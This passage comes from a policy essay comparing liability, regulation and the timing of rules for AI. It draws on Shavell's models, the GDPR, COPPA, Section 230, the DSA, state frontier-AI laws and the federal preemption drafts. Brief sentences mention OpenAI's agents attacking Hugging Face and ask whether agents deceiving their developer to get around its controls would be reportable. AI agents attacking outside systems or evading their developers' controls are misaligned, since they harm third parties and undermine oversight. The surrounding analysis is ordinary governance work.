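The second and third conditions combine in a simple formula. According to Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a company facing only liability takes as much care as if the harm were

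q × min(h, y)

where h is the harm, y is the company's assets and q is the chance that someone sues. Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and could cause $400 billion in damage, with a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit. It will take precautions as if the damage were $25 billion.

Rules have a different weakness, because officials who cannot tell companies apart have to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell therefore found that combining rules with liability is usually best. Liability leads the riskiest companies to take more care than the standard requires, so officials can set the standard lower than they would without liability. But if lawsuits are very unlikely, or companies have very few assets, liability adds nothing to the rule.

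Shavell compares how laws work, not when legislators pass them. Car safety standards apply before each crash, but Congress did not require them until 1966, after decades of deaths. A government can use Shavell's conditions to judge whether a risk needs a rule, but not whether to write it this year or in ten years.

### A chatbot injury and a catastrophe

Liability should work fairly well when a large developer's chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself. The developer knows more than any official about how its model behaves, and the family may have a transcript. OpenAI could easily pay an award of $6 million, like the one KGM won against Meta and Google.

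Liability works less well for small developers, because they may be unable to pay damages. Character.AI is bankrupt, and the $32 million bid for its platform would cover about five awards the size of KGM's if nobody else had a claim on the money. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) mentions requiring companies to hold minimum assets before starting a harmful activity. Compulsory insurance for companion chatbots would serve much the same purpose.

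Liability also fails when the harm is spread thinly across many people. Facebook's arrival at American colleges slightly worsened students' mental health on average, but few students could have proved in court that it had harmed them. If chatbots made millions of teenagers slightly lonelier, only a rule could deal with it. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to handle thousands of similar injuries. Shavell reports estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

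The case for rules is much stronger for a catastrophe. The damage that Amodei fears could exceed everything a developer owns, and the victims might be unable to sue or to show which model was responsible. The developer would still know more than officials about its own system, which normally favours liability, but officials may know other things, such as which groups are trying to obtain a biological weapon. In an extension of his model, Shavell showed that a rule can correct for a risk that companies underestimate. Officials would also have only a handful of frontier developers to examine, so they could avoid applying a crude average standard to all of them.

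The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) argues the opposite for very rare events. Writing and enforcing a rule for each one is slow and expensive, so it may be cheaper to let courts deal with the few that happen. That makes sense for a rare defect in a ladder, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, a problem the same passage lists as a reason to prefer rules.

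### An illustrative model

A simple model can combine Collingridge's question about timing with Shavell's about effectiveness. Its numbers are invented to show how the argument works.

- p is the chance that the harm is real.
- H is the size of the harm if it is real and nobody regulates.
- C is the cost of the rule, including useful products that companies abandon because of it.
- s is the share of the harm that happens before a late rule begins.
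- e is the share of all the harm that an early rule prevents.
- l is the share of the remaining harm that a late rule prevents.

The expected losses are:

Loss if acting early = C + pH(1 − e)

Loss if waiting = p[C + sH + (1 − s)H(1 − l)]

A rule adopted early imposes burdens even if the fear behind it turns out to be mistaken. Waiting until the harm is evident avoids this, but some of the harm will already have happened.

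Suppose C is 10, H is 100, s is 0.4, and e and l are both 0.6. Acting early then costs 10 + 40p. Waiting costs 74p, made up of 10 for the rule, 40 for the harm before it and 24 for the later harm that it fails to prevent, all multiplied by p. Early action is better if p is above 10/34, or about 0.29. In general, it wins when p is greater than

C ÷ (C + H[e − (1 − s)l])

provided that e is larger than (1 − s)l. This compares the share of all harm that each rule would prevent, since a late rule can only affect the part that is still to come.

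| Illustrative case | C | H | s | e | l | Acting early wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules work well | 10 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Companies have grown too strong for a late rule | 10 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Early rule aims at the wrong thing | 10 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Never |
| Regulators enforce both rules badly | 10 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
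| Catastrophe, with no second chance | 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 | Irrelevant | 0.005 |

The catastrophe case shows why someone can reasonably support early frontier rules while doubting that disaster is likely. A rule that costs 10 and prevents only a fifth of the harm is worth having even if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 200. But the result depends heavily on the cost. If the rule delayed medical research and cost 1,000, early action would be worthwhile only if the chance were above one in three. If the rule costing 10 prevented only 1 percent of the harm, the chance would have to be at least about 9 percent. The model therefore supports testing and incident reports more strongly than a long halt in AI research, unless the danger is quite likely.

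The share s depends on how long the harm would otherwise last. Instagram opened in 2010 and Meta settled with the states in 2026. If the app harmed each year's teenagers equally and would have done so for 40 years in total without the settlement, s would be 16/40, or 0.4. A late rule can still do a lot of good when a harm continues for years. If a cyberattack is over in a week, a late rule can only help prevent later attacks.

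### What the GDPR cost

The GDPR offers the most evidence on C, because economists have studied its effects on companies in detail. The most alarming result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that more than a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect in May 2018, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 percent. Successful apps became rarer at nearly the same rate, which suggests the law did not only remove junk. They estimated a long-run loss of 32 percent in consumer surplus, which is the value people get from apps beyond what they pay.

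A response from the University of Oxford (2022) gives a good reason to doubt the size of these effects. Google announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and then removed old apps on a larger scale than ever before. The number of apps in its store fell by more than 116,000 in one day in March 2018, two months before the law applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, after a similar earlier fall.

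Apple's store is an imperfect comparison because its annual fee may already have kept out the small developers whom the GDPR hurt most. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. The survey supports the claim that the law removed some apps more strongly than the app store figures support the claim that it removed a third of them.

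The findings on investment are harder to dismiss. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) describes work by Jian Jia and colleagues, who found that the number of venture capital deals in EU technology companies fell by 26 percent after the GDPR took effect, compared with deals elsewhere. The fall was larger for young companies and those that relied on data, as one would expect if the law caused it. Some investment may have moved from Europe to the United States, though, and the comparison would count it twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in America, and so overstate the damage.

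The law also seems to have strengthened large companies. Johnson reports that it hurt smaller firms more and increased concentration among the vendors that supply websites with data technology. Martin and von Grafenstein began their review, *Innovation and the GDPR*, expecting to find little effect on innovation, but concluded in 2026 that the law was doing significant harm on balance. They reject some of the best-known results, including those on apps and cloud computing, so their conclusion does not depend on the weakest studies. One benefit they describe is a new industry of privacy-compliance software, much of which developed in America.

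These costs would matter for AI rules that, like the GDPR, applied to every company, but a rule for a few frontier developers would not burden a small app studio. The studies also mostly measure losses to companies. Johnson found fewer studies of what people gained, partly because privacy is hard to value. In one survey, Polish students valued four of the law's data rights at €6.50 per person a month.

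### Late for tracking, early for chatbots

The GDPR came late to online advertising and had modest effects on it. In a study cited by Martin and von Grafenstein, European news sites sent each European visitor about 87 tracking cookies from other companies just before the law applied and about 32 just afterwards, but the number then rose again to about 58. Several other studies found that tracking returned almost to its old level within months.

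The disappointing results of a late rule support early regulation only if something about the delay caused them. The industry's power may have lowered l, but enforcement may also have been weak. Johnson notes that regulators did not fine the online advertising industry until the end of 2020, although they had complained about its practices. In the model, if the industry's power lowers only l to 0.2, early action is better above 0.17. If weak enforcement lowers both e and l to 0.2, early action is better only above 0.56.

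The same law, the GDPR, was early for generative AI, since it had applied for more than four years when ChatGPT appeared. Italy could order changes within months, and in December 2026 the Irish regulator reported stopping several companies' plans to train on private messages. These episodes suggest that e is well above zero for personal data. They also show that a broad law written for other purposes can serve as early regulation. But the law also held back some use of AI. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a survey in which 24 percent of firms in Germany's information economy said in 2024 that the GDPR had hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13 percent in 2020, though companies that dislike a law may exaggerate its effects.

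### The children's privacy law of 1998

Congress passed one early law for children online, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It requires websites aimed at children under 13, and other sites that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before they collect the child's personal information. The FTC writes the detailed rules and enforces them.

The law's largest effect was probably one Congress did not intend. Getting parents' consent is expensive, so Facebook, Instagram and many other services barred children under 13 in their terms. Children gave false birthdays, often with a parent's help. The companies had little reason to check, and KGM was able to join Instagram at nine.

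COPPA was still useful two decades later. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims that YouTube had collected children's data without consent and used it to target advertising. YouTube also stopped personalised advertising on videos made for children. No other general federal law would have given the FTC such a clear case. For young children's data, e was above zero, though small for a long time. For teenagers' mental health it was close to zero, because COPPA covers only privacy and only children under 13.

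### Section 230 as an early choice

Section 230 became law two years before COPPA and had much larger effects. In 1995 a New York court had held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. A service that ignored its users' posts would have faced less legal risk. Congress wanted companies to be able to remove offensive material without taking on that risk. In 1997 a federal appeals court read the new law broadly and held that it protected America Online even after the company had learned of false posts about a man.

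Brookings warns that lawmakers who act in the middle of a technological transition "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". It credits the Telecommunications Act's competition rules with avoiding this mistake, but Congress wrote Section 230, part of the same law, with the message boards of the time in mind. Two decades later, companies used Section 230 to defend feeds that chose what each teenager saw next.

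In the model, an early rule prevents harm, but Section 230 removed liability, which Shavell regards as one of the two main ways of controlling harm. It lowered q, the chance that anyone could successfully sue a platform. It also lowered l, because state legislatures and courts had to work around a federal statute when they later responded, as Judge Biedscheid did in New Mexico. Congress has narrowed the statute substantially only once, in 2018. Section 230 is the clearest example in platform law of Dickinson's warning that early legislation can be hard to undo, although it fixed a legal design in place rather than a technical one.

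Defenders of Section 230 reply that services that depend on users' posts might never have grown without it. Copyright law suggests that a weaker shield from liability could have been enough. Section 230 does not cover copyright, and in 1998 Congress gave websites a separate shield that they keep only if they remove infringing material after a complaint. YouTube became one of the largest platforms in the world under that condition. The copyright system has faults, including false complaints that take down lawful videos, so it does not prove that a conditional shield against every kind of claim would have worked as well.

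### Why nobody can test early rules for social media

The French data-protection regulator, CNIL (2025), says a valid study of a law's economic impact needs a policy old enough to have had its full effect, a good estimate of what would have happened without the law (a counterfactual), and independent assessors. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in how people judge that law, but these are ordinary scientific requirements.

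Researchers studying the GDPR can at least compare Europe with other places after 2018, but Johnson doubts that they can find a clean control group in many cases. The law covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, and some global companies applied its standards everywhere, so it also affected countries outside Europe.

Researchers have no early social media law to study. Even if Denmark had restricted endless feeds in 2008, Facebook might have changed its product everywhere, leaving no unregulated country for comparison. Or it might have left Denmark, and researchers would have measured the effects of losing Facebook instead of the effects of regulating it. Economists used Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges to estimate its effects on students, but no college received a regulated version. Australia's age limit is a real test of regulation, but it began two decades after Facebook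 opened.

Governments could get better evidence about AI rules by starting the same rule on different dates in different places. Johnson notes that earlier studies of privacy laws used differences of that kind, whereas the GDPR took effect across the EU on one day. Regions that started later would have less protection in the meantime, which would be hard to justify for a rule on catastrophic risk but easier for a limit on chatbot notifications.

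### Rules that expire or require review

Reviewing a rule after a few years is close to Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to correct, and it changes the model considerably. Suppose the government adopts an early rule and reviews it when a late rule would have begun. If the harm is not real, the government repeals the rule and avoids the rest of its cost. If the harm is real, the government replaces the early rule with the better-informed late rule. Suppose also that the cost spreads evenly over time, so that 4 of the 10 falls before the review.

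| Illustrative case | Permanent early rule wins if p is above | Reviewed early rule wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules work well (e = l = 0.6) | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Early rule aims at the wrong thing (e = 0.2, l = 0.6) | Never | 0.33 |

Reviewing an early rule helps most when the rule is poor, because review keeps it from blocking a better one. This answers much of the objection that legislators know too little to regulate early, since mistakes in the details matter less if legislators actually revisit them.

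A duty to disclose research can also help by shortening the wait for a later rule. Suppose the duty costs 2 and prevents no harm directly, but exposes the harm soon enough to cut s from 0.4 to 0.2. If the later rule prevents 0.6 of the remaining harm, the duty is worth having when p is above about 0.17. Disclosing a document like Meta's 2018 report on "addictive-like" features might have had this effect.

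In COPPA, Congress told the FTC to review its rules within five years. The agency kept them unchanged in 2006, then updated them in 2013 to cover photos, location data and the identifiers that track people between websites. It could not change the age of 13, which was in the statute. If legislators want a review to correct their own largest mistakes, they have to let the agency change the relevant parts of the statute or commit to voting on them again.

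An expiry date means Congress must vote to keep a law, but this does not favour the public in particular. The same 1998 spending law that contained COPPA also barred new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Internet companies and their customers had a strong interest in renewal, and few people campaigned against it. A burdensome safety rule would be harder to renew, because the companies it restrained would only need Congress to do nothing for it to lapse.

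Letting a good rule lapse can be worse than never passing it. In the first case of the model, if the reviewed rule expires because legislators cannot agree and nobody replaces it, the expected loss is 4 + 76p. For every value of p, this is higher than the 74p from waiting. The comparison assumes that a government that waited would eventually pass a good law, which the US record on privacy makes doubtful. A safer design for a divided legislature would keep the rule in force after the review date, require an agency to publish what it had learned, and let the agency adjust the details without a new statute.

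## What laws on advanced AI have borrowed from platform law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 comes close to giving large platforms a rule that regulators can adjust as they learn. It requires the biggest services to look for the harm they cause, reduce it, and let outsiders check the result every year, rather than, for example, limiting how long a teenager may scroll. The EU and three American states now use parts of this method for AI models, although the states may not have taken them from the DSA. California's legislature noted that the main developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

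### How the Digital Services Act works

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Each company reports its own numbers and the European Commission designates the service. Four months later the company has to:

1. assess its "systemic risks" every year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, to minors and to users' mental well-being.
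2. reduce those risks with reasonable and effective measures, which can mean changing the design or the algorithm.
3. pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, and publish the report.
4. open its data to researchers who study those risks.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

TikTok tested the first duty in April 2024, when it launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok withdrew them within days. In August it promised not to bring them back anywhere in the EU. The Commission never had to prove that the rewards had made anyone addicted, which is the main advantage of a proactive duty over a lawsuit like KGM's.

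### What the audits, data requests and fines produced

Companies published the first audits in November 2024. An auditor has to give a negative overall opinion if the company fails even one duty, so readers can learn little from that opinion about how serious the failures were. The detailed findings are also hard to rely on. The Act does not define an acceptable risk to minors, and auditors often measured companies against benchmarks the companies had supplied. Some auditors reached no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, the ones readers most needed to know about.

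Researchers gained the right to request non-public data only in October 2025, so they have had little time to produce findings. They apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the request to the company. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using the right to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

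Fines also came slowly. The Commission opened its first case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later for misleading blue check marks, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. By the end of August 2026, fines totalled €870 million, of which the marketplace AliExpress owed €550 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

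In February 2026 the European Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling and autoplay broke the Digital Services Act (DSA). Judge Biedscheid had declined to restrict the same features at Meta, partly because of Section 230 and the First Amendment, neither of which applies in Europe. So the Commission can use the DSA to regulate the feed itself, but nobody has yet shown that the law has improved teenagers' health.

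The EU could not have learned from any of this when it wrote the AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, five months before the first DSA audits appeared.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

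A regulator has applied an unamended platform statute to ChatGPT, which is the most direct test so far of whether the lessons of platform regulation apply to advanced AI developers. The statute's classification of ChatGPT fits some risks well. OpenAI will have to explain how ChatGPT chooses and ranks its sources, publish an archive of its advertisements and assess the effects on minors. Vetted researchers can ask for the company's data.

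The label is a poor fit for people who use ChatGPT as a companion. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT at night is usually not searching the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear whether the chat function will ever get its own designation. They suggest that OpenAI may have to assess it anyway as a "related system". If the Commission disagrees, the DSA will cover only the part of ChatGPT that has drawn the fewest lawsuits. The threshold also leaves out small companion apps, even though one of the first deaths that led to lawsuits was that of a Character.AI user.

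### The AI laws compared

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

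The California, New York and Illinois laws use a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| | DSA | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
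|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 45 million monthly EU users | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Start | August 2023 for the first platforms | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Assess risks | Yearly and before risky features | Throughout the model's life | Under the developer's own published framework | Same as California | Same as California |
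| Reduce risks | Required | Required | As the framework promises | As the framework promises | As the framework promises |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Code: outside evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit |
| Access for researchers | Through a regulator | Code: evaluators the developer accepts | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | No general duty | Code: 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
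| Risks from internal use | Not covered | Largely exempt | Summary to the state every three months | Same as California | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The DSA's threshold is based on user numbers because a platform's harm grows with its reach, whereas the AI laws use computing power because a model can be dangerous before it has any users. Computing power is a crude measure, but it keeps the rules away from small firms, which the GDPR failed to do. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the states' threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

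The EU's AI Act adopted most of the DSA's method, along with the phrase "systemic risk". Under the Act's preamble, a model built into a designated platform or search engine is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if the DSA already covers the model's risks. ChatGPT is now designated, so lawyers will have to work out how far that presumption helps OpenAI. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* expects the two sets of duties to overlap in places and possibly conflict in others.

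The AI code of practice also has a precedent in platform regulation. Platforms signed an EU code on disinformation in 2018, and Twitter left it in 2023. The Commission later made that code part of the DSA system. A developer that leaves the AI code still has to obey the AI Act, so it would gain less by leaving than Twitter did.

### What the state laws require

The state laws borrowed the DSA's disclosure duties but not its duty to reduce risk. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The state can punish the developer for breaking its promises or misleading the public. Like the FTC's deception cases, this approach is weak when a developer promises little. A framework has to address ten subjects, such as the security of unreleased models, but none of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety for models.

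Penalties are also much lower than in Europe. A developer with $20 billion in revenue that concealed a serious risk would face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion under the DSA's formula and $600 million under the AI Act's, but only $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws were stricter. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the state dropped requirements for a "kill switch" and independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York reduced its penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, partly to bring the law closer to California's.

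Another amendment, which may have mattered more, narrowed some of California's categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A loss of control over a model now counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so the attack would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute at length whether it met that test. The European code is more likely to cover the attack, because it asks for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

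Illinois restored the audit in July 2026. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. Both conditions resemble the DSA's and are also common in financial auditing. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The first DSA audits give that objection some support, but Illinois partly avoids the problem by having auditors check whether the developer followed its own framework. This makes the audit easier but less informative, since a developer can pass by following a weak framework.

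MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time for auditors to build expertise. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict their note-taking.

### When companies withdraw access

The DSA has a researcher clause partly because platforms had shown they could withdraw voluntary access. In 2016, Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading. Journalists and academics used it to track false stories and see which political pages were most popular. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, requires an application and excludes most news organisations.

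X did the same with prices. Twitter had given academics free access to large numbers of posts, but in early 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, it ended free access and began charging from about $42,000 a month for large-scale access. In a survey later that year by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, academics and campaigners reported more than 100 studies of X that they had cancelled, paused or moved to other platforms. The €120 million fine was the first under the DSA for obstructing researchers, but it came almost three years after X changed its terms.

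Outside testing of AI models is at about the stage platform research had reached before 2023. Developers let organisations such as METR examine some models, but decide how long the testers have access and what they see, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. None of the three state laws would stop a developer from ending that access. They require large developers to describe their approach to using outside testers, but a developer could comply by describing a very limited approach. Illinois guarantees access for an auditor, but the developer chooses the auditor.

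Legislators could copy the DSA's solution. A tester would apply to a public agency, which would check the tester's competence and security, and the developer would have to cooperate unless it had a specific reason to refuse. Testers could not then lose access for publishing an embarrassing result. In 2024 hundreds of researchers asked AI developers for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. The European code partly meets this request by asking signatories to give independent evaluators free access after a model's release.

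The DSA's clause would need two changes. First, researchers would need access to private chats, with much stronger protection for the people in them. The clause lets researchers collect whatever is publicly visible on a service, which is a great deal on X but almost nothing on ChatGPT, where conversations are private. They can put their own questions to a public model, but that does not show them what teenagers actually ask. Second, the agency would have to approve fewer people and supervise them more closely. The most useful tests for biological or cyber risk use a model without its safeguards, often before release, and a stolen copy of such a model would do far more damage than a stolen copy of old Facebook posts.

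### Duties without a platform ancestor

The state laws' rules on internal use are new. A feature that Facebook had not launched could not harm many teenagers, so platform law had little reason to cover internal use. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. California's bill would originally have made these summaries public, but legislators made them confidential. The AI Act is weaker here, because its preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights.

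New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the cost of supervision. This requirement falls short of a licence because the statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, and the laws don't let the state refuse it on the ground that a model is dangerous. New York assigned supervision to its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, so the closest precedent is probably financial regulation.

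No law in the table limits how a developer trains a model. California came closest with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. Amodei's proposed waiting period for models that help to build their successors goes further, and has no equivalent in platform law either. The TikTok Lite case is the nearest platform precedent for blocking a release, but the Commission acted after the launch, which would be too late for a model that people can download.

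### The fight over preemption

Federal legislation could replace the state laws before anyone has learned much from them. Supporters of preemption say that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help their foreign competitors. They also argue that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom: "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". Congress and the White House have tried several versions of preemption.

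| Proposal | What would happen to state laws | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | No state regulation of AI for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | States with "onerous" AI laws lose some federal broadband money | In June 2026 the effort had stalled, and no state law has fallen because of it |
| House draft, June 2026 | No state rules on developing models for three years | A draft for comment |
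| White House offer, June 2026 | No state AI regulation for three years, in exchange for online safety bills | Congress has not passed the package |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal law overrides state AI laws | Negotiators had published no text by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October 2026 | Federal law overrides some state laws | Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part |

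The proposal rejected 99–1 offered no federal duties in exchange for replacing state laws, but later versions do. The House draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits every six months and allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A month-long violation could bring a penalty of $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The draft is therefore stricter on catastrophic risk than any of the state laws it would replace.

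Critics object to the limits the draft would put on states. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turns a floor into a "federal ceiling". The draft would also end a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. But states could still regulate how people use AI, so chatbot laws for minors should survive, and probably the consumer suits against OpenAI as well.

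That division does not fit the complaint about conflicting rules well. The three frontier laws share their thresholds and much of their wording, and Mondaq notes that OpenAI has published a governance framework designed to satisfy all of them. State laws on how employers, landlords and insurers use AI vary much more, and the draft would leave those laws in place. The better argument for the division is that a federal office could hire better testers than three states, and the draft would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years.

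The draft's preemption of state laws and its audit requirement would expire together after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies that wanted to keep the preemption would then have to accept the audits too. The 1998 ban on internet access taxes had no such safeguard because it imposed no burden on companies. Congress could still renew the draft's preemption while weakening its audits.

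The White House's offer ties a three-year ban on state AI regulation to unrelated measures that Congress would pass in return: the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill against unauthorised digital replicas of people, and a requirement for age checks. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had forced the 99–1 vote, was negotiating the package. Free speech groups objected to it. Blackburn's own draft from March would have overridden only state laws that conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 in 2024 but the House never voted on it, so its supporters have a reason to accept a bad deal. The package would protect teenagers on Instagram but, depending on its wording, could stop states from protecting them from chatbots.

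Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering stricter rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, says the most advanced developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court, whereas Anthropic's draft would require officials to go to court before blocking a model. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models.

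A federal duty of care would fill the largest gap in the state laws, because a developer could violate it even while following its own framework. It could also give courts a standard to apply, which Dickinson prefers to detailed rules. But if it overrode state laws and Congress left enforcement to a reluctant agency, people would have fewer ways to hold developers accountable than they have now. Section 230 is a warning because it overrode state law without giving any federal agency a duty to protect users.

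The drafts lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some incoming House committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over their work. Democrats won six more governorships in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the population but, their legislators estimate, about 40 percent of the American AI market, so further state laws could set the national standard while Congress negotiates.
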